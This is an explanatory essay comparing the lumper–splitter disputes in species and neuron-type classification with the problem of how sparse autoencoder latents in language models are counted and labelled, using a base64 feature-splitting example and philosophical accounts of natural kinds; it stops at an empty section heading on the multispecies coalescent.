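# Lumping and splitting in species and neuron classification, and what they suggest for labelling features in neural networks

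## What lumping and splitting mean for organisms, neurons and network features

When classifying the same variation, lumpers prefer fewer, broader groups than splitters do. British botanists coined the words for their quarrels over species, and similar quarrels later arose over diseases and types of brain cell. In the 2020s, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks met a similar problem. They use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a network's internal activity into thousands of units, and label each unit with a few words saying what it stands for. The number and breadth of the units depend on a setting that the researchers choose beforehand. A unit may therefore correspond to something in the network, or it may only reflect that setting.

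### Where the words come from

People usually credit the words to Charles Darwin. In 1857 he was counting how many species had recorded varieties in large genera and in small ones (a genus is the rank just above the species). For this he needed floras, the printed catalogues of a region's plants. He asked his friend the botanist Joseph Hooker to think of more of them in *To J. D. Hooker* (1 August 1857), and added, "It is good to have hair-splitters & lumpers."

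Glenn Branch of the US National Center for Science Education (NCSE) describes uses of the words that predate the letter in NCSE's *Whence Lumpers and Splitters?* Charles Babington wrote of a "lumper of species" in a paper he read in 1840 and published in 1844. Edward Newman, who ran a botanical journal, used "hair-splitting" and "lumping" in one sentence in 1845. Branch thinks naturalists probably used both words informally before anyone printed them.

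By 1855 the terms "lumper" and "splitter" were familiar enough for the botanist Hewett Cottrell Watson to use them without explanation in a letter to Darwin, *From H. C. Watson 13 August 1855*. Watson wrote that Hooker, the lumper, would recognise 60,000 species of vascular plants or perhaps far fewer, while the French botanist Alexis Jordan, the splitter, would recognise 300,000. He suggested that a species in Hooker's sense was closer to a genus in Jordan's. Linnaeus, for example, had described the shrubby bramble as one species, but some later botanists divided it into about six and others into 50 to 100.

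Watson complained that his comparisons of plant numbers had no fixed unit. Botanists supposed in theory that species were "actually & essentially distinct", but in practice they used the word for "only an idea of the mind". Darwin found botanists' disagreement over species useful, because if varieties grow by degrees into species, competent botanists ought to differ over where one ends and the next begins. The Darwin Correspondence Project notes that he took the division between lumpers and splitters as evidence of how hard species are to tell apart.

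The problem was easier to settle in medicine. In 1969 the geneticist Victor McKusick described two kinds of mistake in *On Lumpers and Splitters, or the Nosology of Genetic Disease* (nosology is the classification of disease). The first is to give one disease several names, which had sometimes happened when a single gene had many effects and specialists each saw a different one. Wermer described a hereditary disorder of the endocrine glands in 1954, and Zollinger and Ellison described the syndrome named after them in 1955, but physicians later recognised the two as a single condition. The second is to treat several diseases as one because different genes can produce the same appearance. A deaf Amish patient married a deaf Mennonite, and all three of their children could hear normally, which suggested to McKusick that the parents' deafness came from different genes.

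Discovering the underlying cause of an inherited disease can therefore prove a lumper or a splitter wrong, whereas the brambles offered no such test in 1855. When researchers argue over the units of a neural network, they mainly disagree about whether the network contains anything that could provide one.

### What each field sorts

Taxonomists sort organisms, living and fossil, into named groups at ranked levels such as species, genus and family. For a long time they relied mostly on bodily form, summarised over many individuals of a species. *Cell types as species* (Doyle, 2022) describes how molecular data moved attention to DNA sequences from individual organisms. The species is the basic unit, but biologists have never agreed on what makes a group a species. Doyle cites one count of more than 20 definitions by the end of the 1990s and another of 34 two decades later. One definition rests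 on interbreeding, another on a separate line of descent, and another on overall similarity. Despite this disagreement, the organisms are all products of evolution, and the groups form a branching tree because the organisms share ancestors.

Neuroscientists sort individual nerve cells by four main kinds of evidence: shape, pattern of electrical firing, connections to other cells, and gene expression, meaning which genes the cell is currently copying into RNA. Laboratories can now read the RNA of very many cells one at a time, and a group of cells with similar gene expression is called a transcriptomic type. As Doyle points out, different species have different genomes, whereas all the cell types in an animal have the same one. Cell types differ in which genes are active, and that can change while the cell lives. A group of similar cells may therefore share only a cell state, a temporary condition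 such as recent activity, rather than a lasting type. Cell biologists disagree about what a cell type is and even about whether cell types exist. One of them, Allon Klein, called the concept "poorly defined and incredibly useful".

A sparse autoencoder works on a language model's activations. When the model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). In GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the main list at each layer has 768 entries. Single neurons in a network make poor units of study because many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) survey in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. In their setup, a feature is a property such as "mentions a dog", and the network gives each feature a direction in the space of possible activations. When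 there are more features than dimensions, the directions must overlap, so a readout of one feature picks up some of the others. This does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

If that picture is right, one could hope to recover the features by asking which few directions add up to each activation. Engineers train a sparse autoencoder to do this. It rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum:

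$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_m(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_m$$

Here **x** is the activation and **b** is a constant offset. Each of the *m* terms belongs to one latent, which has a direction **d** and a strength *f*. The direction is fixed after training. The strength depends on the input, is never negative, and is zero most of the time. The autoencoder computes each strength by taking a weighted sum of the entries of **x**, with different weights for each latent, adding a constant, and setting negative results (in some designs also small positive ones) to zero. Researchers choose *m*, the dictionary width, before training, and it is usually larger than the number of entries in **x**.

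Training adjusts the directions and weights to make a two-part loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ measures error. The function *S* measures how much latent activity the reconstruction used, in the simplest design by adding up the latents' strengths. The number λ sets how heavily the loss penalises that activity: a higher λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction less accurate. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest latents on each input, and some add a term to revive latents that have stopped responding to anything. No part of the loss measures whether a latent is meaningful; researchers observed afterwards that many latents respond to things a person would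 recognise. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, still describe matching latents to interpretable concepts as an open problem.

Latents have no names after training, so researchers name them by looking at the passages on which each is most active, often on a dashboard that also lists the next words the latent makes more or less likely. Or they give the passages to another language model and ask for a description, as Leask and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini. The resulting phrase is the latent's label. Many papers call the latent itself a "feature", which blurs a useful distinction. Leask and colleagues define a latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as "a learned feature of the SAE rather than a feature of the data". The feature is what the network is supposed to represent, the latent is a measurement of it, and the label is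 a description of that measurement.

### One base64 latent, or three

The standard example of splitting is *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023), which applied sparse autoencoders to a single-layer language model far smaller than any in commercial use. According to a short summary of the same name from Anthropic, where the researchers worked, they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, more strictly called latents.

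Leask and colleagues recount a result in which one latent in a small dictionary was active on base64 text. Base64 encodes arbitrary computer data in 64 printable characters, so "Hello world" becomes SGVsbG8gd29ybGQ=. A larger dictionary had three latents for base64 text. One was active on the letters, another on the digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ASCII, the standard code for plain English characters. Interpretability researchers call it feature splitting when a larger dictionary has several narrow latents where a smaller one had a single broad latent.

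A lumper will say that the network has one base64 feature, which the larger dictionary split because it had spare latents. A splitter will say that there were already three features in the network and that the smaller dictionary combined them. Both explanations fit the autoencoders' results. Watson's problem with units also applies here, since the figure 4,000 depends on how many latents the researchers provided and cannot be used as a count of what the layer represents.

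The example differs from the brambles because the latents are not related by descent, although the word "splitting" suggests an ancestral species dividing into two. Researchers ordinarily train the narrow and the wide dictionary separately on the same network's activations, so none of the three latents descends from the broad one. Comparing latents is much like classifying diseases. McKusick observed that the classifier of diseases, unlike the taxonomist, builds no family tree and asks little more than whether syndromes A and B are one entity or two.

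The three descriptions also overlap, so a single stretch of base64 can fit all three. The base64 string for "Hello world", for example, contains letters, contains the digits 8, 2 and 9, and decodes to ASCII. By contrast, a botanist who splits the bramble into fifty species expects each bush to belong to just one of them.

### Activations as specimens, or latents as specimens

Doyle opens his comparison of cell types and species with a warning from the biologist J. H. Woodger, who wrote in 1945 that the relief of finding a good metaphor can stop people from doing the analysis that should replace it. For network features, that analysis has to begin by deciding which of two candidates corresponds to the single plant or the single cell.

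| | Taxonomy | Neuroscience | Activations as specimens | Latents as specimens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen | an organism | a nerve cell | one activation | one latent |
| Type | a species | a cell type | a latent | a label |
| Types per specimen | one species | normally one | dozens | usually one |
| Does the specimen exist before anyone sorts it? | yes | yes | yes | no |

Treating activations as the specimens is the more natural choice for anyone who has watched a clustering program sort cells. An autoencoder likewise takes in unsorted data and produces groups, and its dictionary width corresponds roughly to the number of clusters. Activations are also real in the way cells are, because the network computes its activation for a base64 token whether or not anyone trains an autoencoder on it.

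The comparison with cell types is difficult because a cell normally has one type, while a network activation usually has many active latents at once. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders of different widths on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. An average activation had about 35 active latents in the narrowest dictionary, with 768 latents, and about 44 in the widest, with 98,304. The dictionary grew 128-fold, but the number of latents active on each input rose by only about a quarter.

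The many groups an organism belongs to are nested. A bramble is a *Rubus*, a member of the rose family and a flowering plant, and anyone who knows the species can infer the others. The forty latents active on a token need not nest; they might concern the file format, the language of the surrounding text and the position in a line. They also differ from partial membership in several types. Doyle mentions a proposal to treat cell types as fuzzy sets, in which a cell has some probability of belonging to each of several archetypes. Those probabilities express how well a cell fits competing types. Active latents do not compete in that sense, because the reconstruction adds them together and needs all of them.

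In this respect a latent is more like a trait than a species. A bush can be both thorny and white-flowered without any dispute about what it is, and two latents being active on the same token isn't evidence of a badly drawn boundary. An activation also belongs to only one token in one text, so the distinction between type and state has no clear counterpart for it. A neuroscientist who suspects that two cells differ only in state can, at least in principle, follow a cell over time and see whether the difference lasts.

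Treating latents as the specimens and labels as the types removes the difficulty about membership, because a latent usually gets one label. It also reveals a step that the other alignment hides, since somebody still has to name the three latents that the wide dictionary produces. A labeller may call all three "base64", which lumps what the autoencoder split, or may give each a different label. The width of the dictionary does not determine which they choose, and two labellers looking at the same latents can disagree, as Hooker and Jordan did.

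A more basic problem is that brambles and neurons exist before anyone classifies them, whereas a latent is a product of training an autoencoder. It depends on the researcher's choice of width, sparsity penalty, text and seed (the random starting point of a training run). Botanists who disagree about a bramble can go back to the same bush, but a researcher who doubts the broad base64 latent and trains a wider autoencoder may find no exact counterpart there.

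Biologists influence which specimens they get, but they select among things that already exist. Collectors overlook plants, and early surveys of neurons sampled some kinds of cell much more heavily than others. McKusick described a case closer to that of latents. While physicians still counted homocystinuria as part of the Marfan syndrome, a table showing how often each symptom occurred in Marfan patients was of doubtful use, because the definition of the disease had determined who was in the table. He warned that such figures are circular without a test independent of the symptoms. Even so, the patients existed regardless of how the disease was defined, whereas the method that produces latents supplies both the individuals and the rule for including them.

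Latents still have to reconstruct real activations, so they are not arbitrary. Leask and colleagues show a latent from the 768-wide dictionary that closely matches one from a dictionary twice as wide. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, and both latents are strongly active on the same inputs. The wider dictionary also has a latent for the phrase "make sure", but its closest matches in the narrower one have a similarity of only about 0.3. So some latents stay almost the same when the dictionary is widened, while others have no close match in the narrower one. Good scores on the usual tests do not distinguish latents that reflect the network from latents that owe more to the procedure that produced them. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained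 ones on several of these tests.

The appropriate alignment depends on the question. Some questions are about how a method divides up the network's activity, such as how many groups it returns, whether the variation between them is continuous, whether other evidence supports a boundary, and whether a second training run finds the same groups. For these, the activations are the specimens and the latents are the types, although each specimen has dozens of types. The latents are the specimens when the question is about naming, such as whether the three base64 latents should share a label, or what happens to that label when a new dictionary replaces them. In that case, a new dictionary also brings new specimens.

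## When a group counts as a natural category

A group is a natural category when its members share many properties for a common underlying reason, so that findings about some members support inferences about the others. Gold is a natural category. A chemist who measures the melting point and density of one pure sample can expect the next sample to have the same ones. Objects that weigh less than a kilogram also resemble one another, but someone who studies a few of them learns nothing else about the rest. The broad base64 latent and the three narrower latents each pick out a group of activations that are alike in some way, but that likeness alone doesn't show that the group is a natural category.

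Philosophers call such a group a "natural kind", and they disagree about what makes a group one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* pairs three views with the cases they seem to suit: essences with chemical elements, clusters of properties with species, and "promiscuous realism", which allows many equally good ways of sorting the same things, with psychiatric categories. Some biologists and philosophers think a species is a single, very large individual rather than a category.

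### Essences

An essence is a property that makes a thing what it is, so every member of the group must have it. For example, an atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons, and that number explains why gold behaves as it does. Doyle quotes the philosopher David Hull, who wrote that "slots in the periodic table remain forever open", meaning that an atom with 79 protons is gold wherever and whenever it arose.

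Species do not work like this, because they are evolving lineages, and the descendants of any population may lose a trait that all its members once had. Essentialist definitions of cell types fail too, although neurons look more promising than species because a body makes the same type of cell again and again. Doyle notes that two groups of biologists independently compared cell types to the elements, but Slater (2013), in *Cell Types as Natural Kinds*, had already argued against essences for cells. In Doyle's summary of the argument, an essence would have to be intrinsic to the cell, belong to all cells of the type and to no others, and explain why those cells share further properties. A neuron's connections, for example, are not intrinsic to it. Zeng and Sanes (2017), in *Neuronal cell-type classification*, point out that a neuron's place in a circuit can change when it loses its inputs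 or targets, although nothing has directly changed in the neuron itself.

The obvious candidate for a feature's essence is its direction. An activation belongs to the group if it has a large enough component along that direction, a property that is intrinsic to the activation and shared by all and only the members. But a direction drawn at random would define a group just as neatly. Only Slater's condition about further properties would exclude that group, since there is no reason to expect its members to have much else in common.

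### Species as individuals

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin proposed, as a "radical solution to the species problem", that a species is one thing extended in space and time, as an organism is. Hull defended a similar view. On this view, individual tigers are parts of their species as a liver and a brain are parts of one body, and parts need not resemble each other. Descent unites them, so animals exactly like tigers that evolved on another planet would not be tigers. According to Doyle, systematists now widely accept this view.

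The cells of one type have no such connection to one another, as Slater argued. Zeng and Sanes note that when a cell divides in the vertebrate spinal cord and one daughter becomes a motor neuron, the other may become a motor neuron, a different kind of neuron, or an astrocyte, which is a support cell. They also note that in the retina a single progenitor cell can give rise to all the major classes of neuron. A family tree of cell divisions therefore does not reproduce the groups that neuroscientists find by comparing the cells.

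Detlev Arendt and colleagues define cell types by their evolution from earlier cell types. Zeng and Sanes quote the definition as a set of cells that "change in evolution together" and are more closely related to each other than to other cells. This gives cell types a history like that of species. The definition is hard to apply because biologists have the necessary data in only a few cases, and Zeng and Sanes think it more realistic to classify cells within one species first and study their evolution afterwards. Zeng wrote in a 2022 review that researchers can often match cell types between related species only at a coarse level, partly because the intermediate species are extinct.

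Two networks trained from separate random starting points share no ancestor. If features were individuals in Ghiselin's sense, their base64 features would be two different things, however alike they were. Anyone who says that two such networks have "the same feature" must therefore mean that both contain features of the same kind. Fine-tuning is an exception because the new model starts from the old one's weights, so it makes sense to ask whether an old feature survived in altered form.

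### Clusters of properties

The philosopher Richard Boyd described natural kinds as homeostatic property clusters, which are sets of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No member needs to have all the properties, so a tiger with three legs and no stripes can still be a tiger. For species, one proposed mechanism is the genetic coherence of the population.

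Slater argued that a variant of Boyd's account fits cell types best, because cell types have something in common with both individuals and kinds. He began by observing that people learn a great deal about human muscle cells by studying those of mice. Essences and family trees of cell division do not explain why this works, but a shared mechanism could. Slater also accepted that cells can legitimately be classified in several ways, such as by developmental history, structure, function or location. In later work he dropped the requirement of a mechanism. On this later view, a cluster counts as a kind if its properties occur together stably enough to support inferences, and what makes them stable is a separate question.

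Neuroscientists do have a candidate for the mechanism. Arendt and colleagues propose that a new cell type needs its own core regulatory complex, a set of transcription factors (proteins that turn genes on and off) that act together. The complex gives the cell a coordinated pattern of gene expression, which would explain why many of its properties occur together. According to Zeng, biologists have identified such master transcription factors in a number of neuron types in worms, flies and mice. Identifying the mechanism behind a cluster takes much longer than finding the cluster, and Zeng still considers it an open question how far transcriptomic clusters represent true cell types.

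Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, revise Boyd's account further by replacing homeostasis, the maintenance of a steady state, with homeorhesis, the maintenance of a steady course. Cell types are one of their examples. A developing cell changes constantly, so it may be easier to say what keeps it on its path than what keeps it the same. They think such paths help explain the gaps between kinds, but that practical considerations and values also shape the categories scientists adopt.

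### Conventions chosen for a purpose

Some biologists think that species and cell types are only human constructs, imposed on continuous variation for convenience. Zeng and Sanes come close to this view in their working definition. In principle, they write, neurons belong to different types if they serve different functions, but researchers can seldom determine a single neuron's function. They therefore define a type as a population of neurons whose properties are "homogeneous within the population but differ from those of other neurons". This definition leaves open how homogeneous the population must be and includes no mechanism.

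The definition serves particular purposes, one of which is to let laboratories study the same neurons repeatedly. Zeng and Sanes recall Francis Crick's complaint about papers in which 25% of the neurons behave one way and 37% another, with no indication of their type. Researchers also want to mark or manipulate a chosen type with genetic tools, which is easier if they define the type by its genes. Largely for these practical reasons, Zeng and Sanes recommend prioritizing molecular criteria for now when different properties give different groupings. A researcher with other purposes could choose other criteria and get different types.

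But Zeng and Sanes also tell their readers to treat groupings as hypotheses to test, which means a grouping can be false, unlike a mere convention. Their definition is a provisional way of finding types that they believe exist. Lubiana and Nakaya set a looser standard in *Towards a pragmatic definition of cell type*, where a cell type is any class of cell that is explicitly defined, identifiable within a taxon and theoretically useful. A similar rule for features would admit the broad base64 latent and all three narrow ones, as long as each was useful for something.

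Some definitions of a feature already depend on usefulness to people. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod defines features as patterns of activation that can be interpreted. On this definition, whether a pattern is a feature depends partly on who is interpreting it. Promiscuous realism is less relative because, although it allows a cook and a botanist to sort the same plants differently, each has to track similarities that the plants really have.

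### One species concept and many criteria

Biologists who agree that species are real may still disagree about how many there are. De Queiroz (2005) tried to explain why in *A Unified Concept of Species and Its Consequences*. Biologists use many definitions of a species. Those who recognise a species wherever a population has some fixed distinguishing trait commonly count many more species than those who require that populations be unable to interbreed.

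De Queiroz thought that another definition based on another property would only add to the disagreement. He noticed that practically all existing definitions treat a species as a segment of a lineage, the line of ancestry and descent that a population forms through time. They differ in what else they require, such as reproductive isolation or a distinct ecological niche. He proposed keeping only the shared requirement, that a species is a separately evolving lineage, and using the other properties as evidence that two lineages have separated.

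The criteria conflict because a lineage meets them at different times. Suppose a river divides a population of beetles. At first, the beetles on the two banks come to differ in average size. Later, all those on one bank have a spot that those on the other lack. Later still, beetles from opposite banks no longer recognise each other as mates. De Queiroz's diagram of this process has eight such properties. Everyone will count one species before the first property appears and two after the last. In the grey zone between, the count depends on which property a biologist requires. The properties can appear in different orders in different groups, so biologists cannot resolve the conflict by agreeing on a stage at which one species becomes two.

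De Queiroz accepts some awkward consequences of his proposal. Two lineages that nobody can tell apart are still two species if they are evolving separately, and they can fuse into one if the barrier between them disappears. Evidence of separation can also mislead. Mitochondrial DNA passes down through mothers, so if females stay close to where they were born, it may suggest two lineages where there is only one.

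Doyle asks whether a similar diagram would fit cell types, with shape, physiology, location and gene expression among the criteria. When these criteria conflict, biologists may disagree about whether they are seeing two types or a single type in two states.

Features could have a grey zone too. Suppose that strengthening the latent for base64 letters has the same effect on the model's output as strengthening the one for digits, although a person can easily describe the difference between them. They count as two features if each feature needs a distinct description, but as one if it needs a distinct effect. Unlike the beetles, the two latents are not diverging. A finished network's weights are fixed, so the criteria will not all come to agree later. The comparison is closer during training, when a network may gradually start to treat letters and digits differently.

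De Queiroz could reconcile the species concepts because they shared an idea worth keeping, that species evolve separately. It is harder to find a shared idea that is as useful for features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the word "feature": a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a component of a circuit, meaning a part of the network that causally contributes to some behaviour. Researchers can intervene on all four. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly describes features as manipulable internal objects associated with concepts of interest. But researchers can intervene on any direction, including a random one, so this criterion is much less useful for identifying features than separate evolution is for identifying species.

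In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers raises the further difficulty that some units of a sparse autoencoder may correspond to concepts and others to whole propositions, attitudes, or properties of the system itself. He uses "feature" as a neutral word for all of these. De Queiroz regards the category "species" as a natural kind, apart from any claim about particular species such as tigers or brambles. The category "feature" does not yet have that standing, even if some particular features turn out to be natural categories.

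### What could hold a feature together

Boyd's account is the most useful one for features because it tolerates exceptions and gives researchers something to look for. In a base64 feature, three properties would have to occur together: the direction is active on base64 text, the network then predicts more base64 text, and changing the activation along that direction changes the prediction. If these properties reliably occur together, there should be an explanation for it.

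The explanation might lie in the training data. Base64 text looks the way it does because a standard fixes its 64 characters and how they encode data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue more generally in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that training data inherit structure from the world, and that a network generalises to new inputs to the extent that it has learned this structure. Networks trained on randomised data may memorise it, but they never generalise.

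This makes base64 a natural category of text, but not necessarily a natural category inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal signal, and its content, which is what the signal represents. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. A network could handle base64 well using several unrelated vehicles, none of which corresponded to base64 as a whole.

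The training objective is another possible explanation, but the language model and the sparse autoencoder have different objectives. A language model is trained to predict the next token. This favours treating inputs alike when they call for the same continuation, so the network could develop one direction for them. The sparse autoencoder's objective affects only the autoencoder. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents colours and shapes separately. A wide dictionary may still have a latent for "blue square", because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. In that case the group results from the penalty and may play no part in the network's own computation.

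Finally, the computation that uses the direction could hold the feature together. Later parts of the network take weighted sums of an activation's entries, and each set of weights is itself a direction. Two activations with the same component along that direction produce the same sum, however much they differ otherwise, so anything that depends only on the sum is the same for both. If a large sum makes base64 characters more likely and English words less likely, changing the sum will change both probabilities. This is the closest parallel to a core regulatory complex, in which a few transcription factors affect many genes. Researchers can also test this by changing the component along the direction and checking whether the expected effects occur together.

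Many later parts of the network use the same activation, each with its own weights, which complicates the parallel. One part might respond to base64 in general while another responds only to the digits. The lumper's feature and the splitter's would then both exist, because a different part of the network responds to each. This would support a promiscuous realism with a definite physical basis, and it would explain why looking at activations alone does not settle whether to lump or split.

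Evolution explains why animals have a certain type of neuron, and the regulatory complex explains why a particular cell keeps its properties. Similarly, the data and the objective can explain how a network came to have a direction, while the later computation explains why the direction has its effects. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, build on this kind of unity when they argue that a model has conceptual understanding once it forms features as directions and learns the connections those features involve.

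"Homeostatic" is still a poor word for a trained network. A cell has to keep its identity while its molecules are replaced, and a species has to persist while its members die. The weights of a trained network do not change, so nothing has to be maintained over time. The relevant test is whether the properties also occur together on untried texts. Slater's later requirement of stability fits this test better than Boyd's requirement of a mechanism, although knowing the mechanism would help researchers predict where the stability will fail.

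### The demand for canonical units

Much interpretability research has looked for something stricter than natural categories. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that it has no rival versions, includes every feature needed to explain the network, and contains only units that do not break down into smaller ones. They are unsure whether such a set exists, and their experiments suggest that sparse autoencoders do not find one.

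Biologists have never had canonical units either. The list of species is not unique, because different species concepts produce different lists from the same organisms. The list is also incomplete, and Zeng says nobody knows whether biologists have identified all the cell types in an organism. More fieldwork and sequencing could complete both lists, but they would not make species atomic, or indivisible into smaller units. Conservation biologists distinguish "evolutionarily significant units" within traditional species, and de Queiroz would count many of these units as species. He even allows one species to be nested inside another.

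The roundworm *C. elegans* is the closest neuroscience has come to a canonical list of neurons. Each of its neurons can be uniquely identified, and researchers published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. But a complete list of cells does not determine how to group them into types. Even the chemical elements, which come closest to being canonical categories, can be divided further for some purposes, as when physicists separate them into isotopes by the number of neutrons.

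Interpretability researchers can therefore give up on canonical units without giving up on natural categories. However, the biological precedent doesn't show that any particular latent is a natural category. Tigers and motor neurons count as natural categories because people could learn about some of them by studying others, and a latent has to meet the same standard.

### Whether networks have features of their own

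Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that features in neural networks count as natural categories. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists cannot see but posit to explain what they can see. A network that performs well on unfamiliar data must have learned some of the structure behind the data, and they think this structure exists in the network for researchers to extract. The argument resembles a well-known defence of scientific realism, which holds that the success of physics would be a miracle if nothing like electrons existed. Interpretability researchers also have an advantage over biologists, because they can inspect every weight in a network and repeat an experiment exactly.

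Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful if the intermediate activations it predicts closely match those of the network at each layer. This test is stricter than predicting the right output, and it would expose explanations that reach the right output through the wrong intermediate steps. But it may not decide between lumpers and splitters. If a dictionary with one base64 latent and a dictionary with three rebuild the same activations equally well, both will match the network layer by layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that someone who believes a network implements one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out, and that a preference for simple explanations does not always leave just one.

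In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (August 2024), Lewis Smith questions whether interpretable directions are the basic units of everything a network does. This idea combines two claims, either of which could be false on its own. A network might represent things as directions that mean nothing to a person, and some of what it does might not depend on directions at all. In his replies to readers, Smith traces the idea partly to research on toy models, which encouraged people to assume that anything they could not explain with linear subspaces would act more or less as noise. Sparse autoencoders then seemed "magically" to find many interpretable features, and he agrees that researchers should have been more suspicious.

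A list of a network's features could leave out some of its tendencies, as an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows. Someone who has played against a chess program may correctly say that it likes to get its queen out early, even though nothing in the program represents that aim. The tendency results from many rules working together, so a complete list of what the program represents would not include it. The example is not evidence against any feature that researchers have found. The base64 direction, for instance, could still be natural in a network with many such tendencies.

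Other researchers reply that a unit can be useful even if the network does not use it. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* describes dictionaries of increasing width for a set of twenty data points. The widest has one latent for each point, so it reconstructs the data perfectly with very little activity but amounts to a list of cases. The writer once thought this made such dictionaries useless, but now thinks that working through cases can help people understand a network. The post also describes a serious drawback. If the latents differ from what the network actually uses, an algorithm described in terms of them will probably behave differently from the network in new situations. A natural category should support inference to new situations, so this defence works best for researchers who want to summarise data they already have.

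Leask and colleagues are pragmatic too, and suggest trying several dictionary widths to see which suits the task. Williams and colleagues give a philosophical reason for doing so. They think feature splitting looks like a failure only if you assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists don't need that assumption, because mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing can be a single step in the explanation of a circuit, and can itself be explained by the opening and closing of ion channels. Researchers choose the level that suits their purpose.

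The ion channel example is only loosely analogous to base64, because ion channels are parts of a neuron and explain how it fires. The latent for base64 digits is not a part of the broad base64 latent and doesn't explain how it works. Their relationship is more like that of a species to its genus. But Williams and colleagues also defend a broader pluralism, in which scientists use several cross-cutting models and judge each by how well it supports prediction, causal understanding and intervention, a test that a random direction would normally fail.

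Pluralism of this kind is compatible with realism. For Dennett, a pattern is real if noticing it lets someone describe or predict things more efficiently than by listing every detail. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies this idea to language models and argues that grammatical structure can be real without a hard-coded circuit for it. It also expresses doubt that interpretability research will give a clear answer about which algorithms are real. By Dennett's standard, the broad base64 feature and the narrow ones could all be real if each lets researchers predict something about the network that would be harder to predict from the others.

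## How clustering methods set the number of species and neuron types

Most clustering methods need a setting that determines, directly or indirectly, how many groups they return. Researchers can't choose this setting by trying several and keeping the one that fits the data best, because fit improves with every extra group even when the data contain no groups.

Suppose the leaves of a shrub vary in length so evenly that, on a scale from 0 to 1, every length is equally common. A botanist who treats them as one group can measure how well the group describes them by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. An even spread of width *w* has a variance of *w*²/12, which here is 1/12. If the botanist cuts the range into *k* equal parts, each part is 1/*k* wide, and the variance within the groups becomes

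$$\frac{1}{12k^2}$$

The variance within groups is 0.083 for one group, 0.021 for two and 0.005 for four. Two groups remove 75% of the variance and four remove 94%, even though the cuts don't match any real division among the leaves. The popular algorithm *k*-means would make nearly the same cuts. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each leaf to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its leaves, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

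Splitting the data reduces the variance more when there are real groups. If half the leaves measured between 0.2 and 0.3 and the other half between 0.7 and 0.8, two groups would remove almost 99% of the variance. A better fit is therefore evidence of groups only if the improvement is larger than ungrouped data would give. The same caution applies to a sparse autoencoder, whose reconstruction error normally falls as the dictionary gets wider.

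Counts also rise because more data reveal smaller differences. Two neighbouring populations of shrubs may differ in average leaf length by half a percent, and someone who measures enough leaves will detect it. Unlike the cuts in the even range, this difference is real, but it may be too small to justify two names. Researchers can use a statistical test to reject splits that don't reflect a real difference, but not to judge whether a small real difference matters.

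### Numerical taxonomy

In the 1950s and 1960s the biologists Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath tried to make classification repeatable by turning it into a calculation. In their method, numerical taxonomy, a taxonomist scores each organism on as many traits as possible, gives every trait equal weight, and computes how similar each pair is. An algorithm joins the most similar organisms into groups, then joins those groups into larger ones, until all the organisms belong to one tree. The taxonomist draws a line across the tree at some level of similarity, and each branch that crosses the line becomes a group.

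Two taxonomists who follow the same clustering procedure get the same groups, which Hooker and Jordan never did. But they have to agree on the procedure, starting with how to measure similarity. Suppose a taxonomist records the presence or absence of ten traits in three plants. Plant X has only trait 1, plant Y has only trait 2, and plant Z has traits 1, 3, 4 and 5. If shared absences count as similarity, X agrees with Y on eight traits and with Z on seven, so X belongs with Y. If only shared presences count, X and Y share none, while X and Z share one of the four traits that either has, so X belongs with Z.

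The rule for joining groups can also change the result, even when the measurements stay the same. For example, a botanist might divide five plants into two groups by leaf length, with leaves 10, 12, 14.1, 16.3 and 18.8 centimetres long. One common rule, single linkage, measures the distance between groups by their closest members. It puts the first four plants together and leaves the last one alone. Another, complete linkage, uses the most distant members. It puts the first two plants in one group and the other three in the second.

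Biologists call a species defined by this kind of clustering a phenetic species. Doyle describes the concept as "highly operational, with little explicit theoretical basis". Anyone can apply it, but it gives no reason to prefer one measure of similarity to another or to separate clusters at a particular height. De Queiroz's idea that species are separately evolving lineages supplies a theory, and DNA sequences seemed to offer a way to detect those lineages directly.

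### The dispute over the multispecies coalescent

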